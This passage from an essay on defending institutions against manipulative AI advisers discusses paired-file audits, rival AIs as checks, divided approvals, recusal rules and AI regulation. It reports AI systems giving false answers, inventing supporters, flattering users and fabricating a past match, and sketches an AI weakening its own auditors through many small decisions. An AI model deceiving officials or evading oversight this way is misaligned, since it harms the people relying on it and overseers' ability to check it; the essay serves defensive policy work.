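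Those auditors could learn more by giving the AI pairs of nearly identical files than by reading pages at random. Each pair would describe two small offices with the same budget and record, only one of which checks the AI's work. If the AI recommended closing that office in 70 cases out of 100 and the other in 40, concern for public money couldn't explain the difference. The experiment that exposed Opus 4.8's false answers about another AI's refusals used the same idea. The AI might recognise these files as a test too, but the auditors could make that less likely by building them from real cases.

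### When rival AIs would expose each other

Mercier notes that a town's only newspaper can print something false without anyone correcting it, whereas competing papers point out one another's mistakes. Several AI systems might check one another for a ministry in the same way. However, according to the discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, rival AIs may not be in a position to catch each other's lies. An AI that receives only the first system's briefing cannot know about an error the briefing left out, so it also needs the files behind the briefing.

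It also needs a reason to report problems. A second copy of the same model is a poor choice because it may have the same goals or blind spots. In that experiment on refusals, models from other developers gave far fewer false answers than Claude models did. A competing company's system also has no obvious interest in protecting the first one. But if both systems learn from the deputy minister's ratings, both may learn not to mention things that annoy her.

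Competition also gives rivals a reason to make false accusations, which could win them customers. Even an honest rival would raise many false alarms if serious deception were rare. Suppose one briefing in 1,000 is seriously deceptive, and a rival AI catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It would flag about 21 of every 1,000 briefings, and about 20 of those would be honest. An official who investigated ten alarms and found nothing would probably ignore the next one.

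Rival AIs are most useful when their accusations are easy to check. A deputy minister can confirm in a minute that a briefing omits the error on page 14 of the March file, but she couldn't settle an argument between two AIs over whether the briefing is manipulative. Rival AIs therefore work well for exposing false figures and missing documents, but badly for matters of judgment, such as whether cutting a budget shows that a minister is decisive.

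### Dividing decisions and checking identities

Institutions can also limit what an AI gains by persuading someone. Most of the necessary rules already exist, because governments have long had to deal with bribery, forgery and biased advisers.

| Rule | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Two officials in different departments must approve a decision | Influence over a single official | An AI that briefs both of them |
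| Each account and each approval must belong to a verified person | Invented supporters and forged signatures | Real people who act for an AI |
| Officials must record who lobbied them and which documents an AI drafted | Secret lobbying, and proxies who hide their source | An aim that the AI's owner doesn't know about |
| Large decisions need evidence that the AI did not select | Omissions, selective evidence and invented facts | A large decision split into many small ones |

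Dividing authority is the best protection against an AI that needs one quick success. Mythos 5 could invent any number of supporters, but it still needed the maintainer's consent. Identity checks would have stopped it earlier by preventing it from creating the supporters. They would not help against the deputy minister's briefing system, which works openly under its own name.

The most useful safeguard against a trusted adviser is to check its claims against independent evidence. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group banned Israeli fans from a football match on the advice of West Midlands Police, who had relied partly on an earlier match that an AI had made up. A call to the club that had supposedly hosted it would have exposed the mistake. Institutions can't check every claim this way, so they have to reserve such checks for decisions that matter. This gives an AI seeking influence a reason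 to keep each decision small. To weaken an audit office, it might recommend leaving one auditor's post vacant in March, extending the deadline for reports in June, and moving the files to another building in September. Without anyone having decided to close the office, it would hardly function by the end of the year.

A ministry could prevent this by defining important decisions by subject instead of size. For example, it could bar its AI from advising on anything that affects the people who check the AI, including their budget, staff and access to files. Judges and civil servants already have to step aside when they have a personal interest in a case. The ministry would need to list the subjects in advance, because otherwise an AI that sorted the deputy minister's papers could decide which ones counted as important.

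Rules that require two officials to approve each decision, with verified signatures and independent evidence, do little about an AI that gains influence by working well and honestly. A ministry can follow all of them while its staff gradually forget how to do the work themselves. Regular exercises in which staff handle a week's cases without the AI would at least show how much skill they had lost.

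### Laws and company policies

Most laws and policies on AI manipulation target people or companies, and only partly apply to an AI acting for itself. The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering that case. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

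The ban applies if a system's objective or effect is to distort behaviour, so a regulator needn't prove that the company intended it. The ban can therefore cover a system that learned manipulation in training. But the briefing about the audit office might still fall outside the ban, because closing a small office doesn't obviously cause anyone significant harm. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where manipulation of an official could be most dangerous.

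The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers the deputy minister's case better. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four serious risks. One is harmful manipulation, including of people who make high-stakes decisions, and another is loss of control over a model, so together they cover an AI that manipulates people for its own ends. Signing the code is voluntary, but EU law requires these developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine those who don't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

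Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. The framework deals separately with models that might themselves undermine human control. Measuring manipulative ability would help assess both risks, but DeepMind's experiments showed that counting manipulative techniques isn't enough.

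In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it must test for and guard against before releasing a model. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, including its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The ban gives OpenAI grounds to close the account of a firm that uses ChatGPT to lobby a ministry. But if the model itself were steering the ministry's decisions, the account would belong to the ministry, and closing it would penalize the institution being manipulated. Only the rules for how models should behave address that case, and GPT-4o broke those rules the same month by flattering users.

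According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures remain voluntary. A company can therefore drop a test that its competitors still run, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Even a binding rule relies heavily on developers to find the problem, because they have the model and its training records, while the ministry has the briefings and the files. Unless they share these, neither can easily tell whether the model left a procurement error out of a briefing by accident, out of a habit that training rewarded, or as part of a plan.
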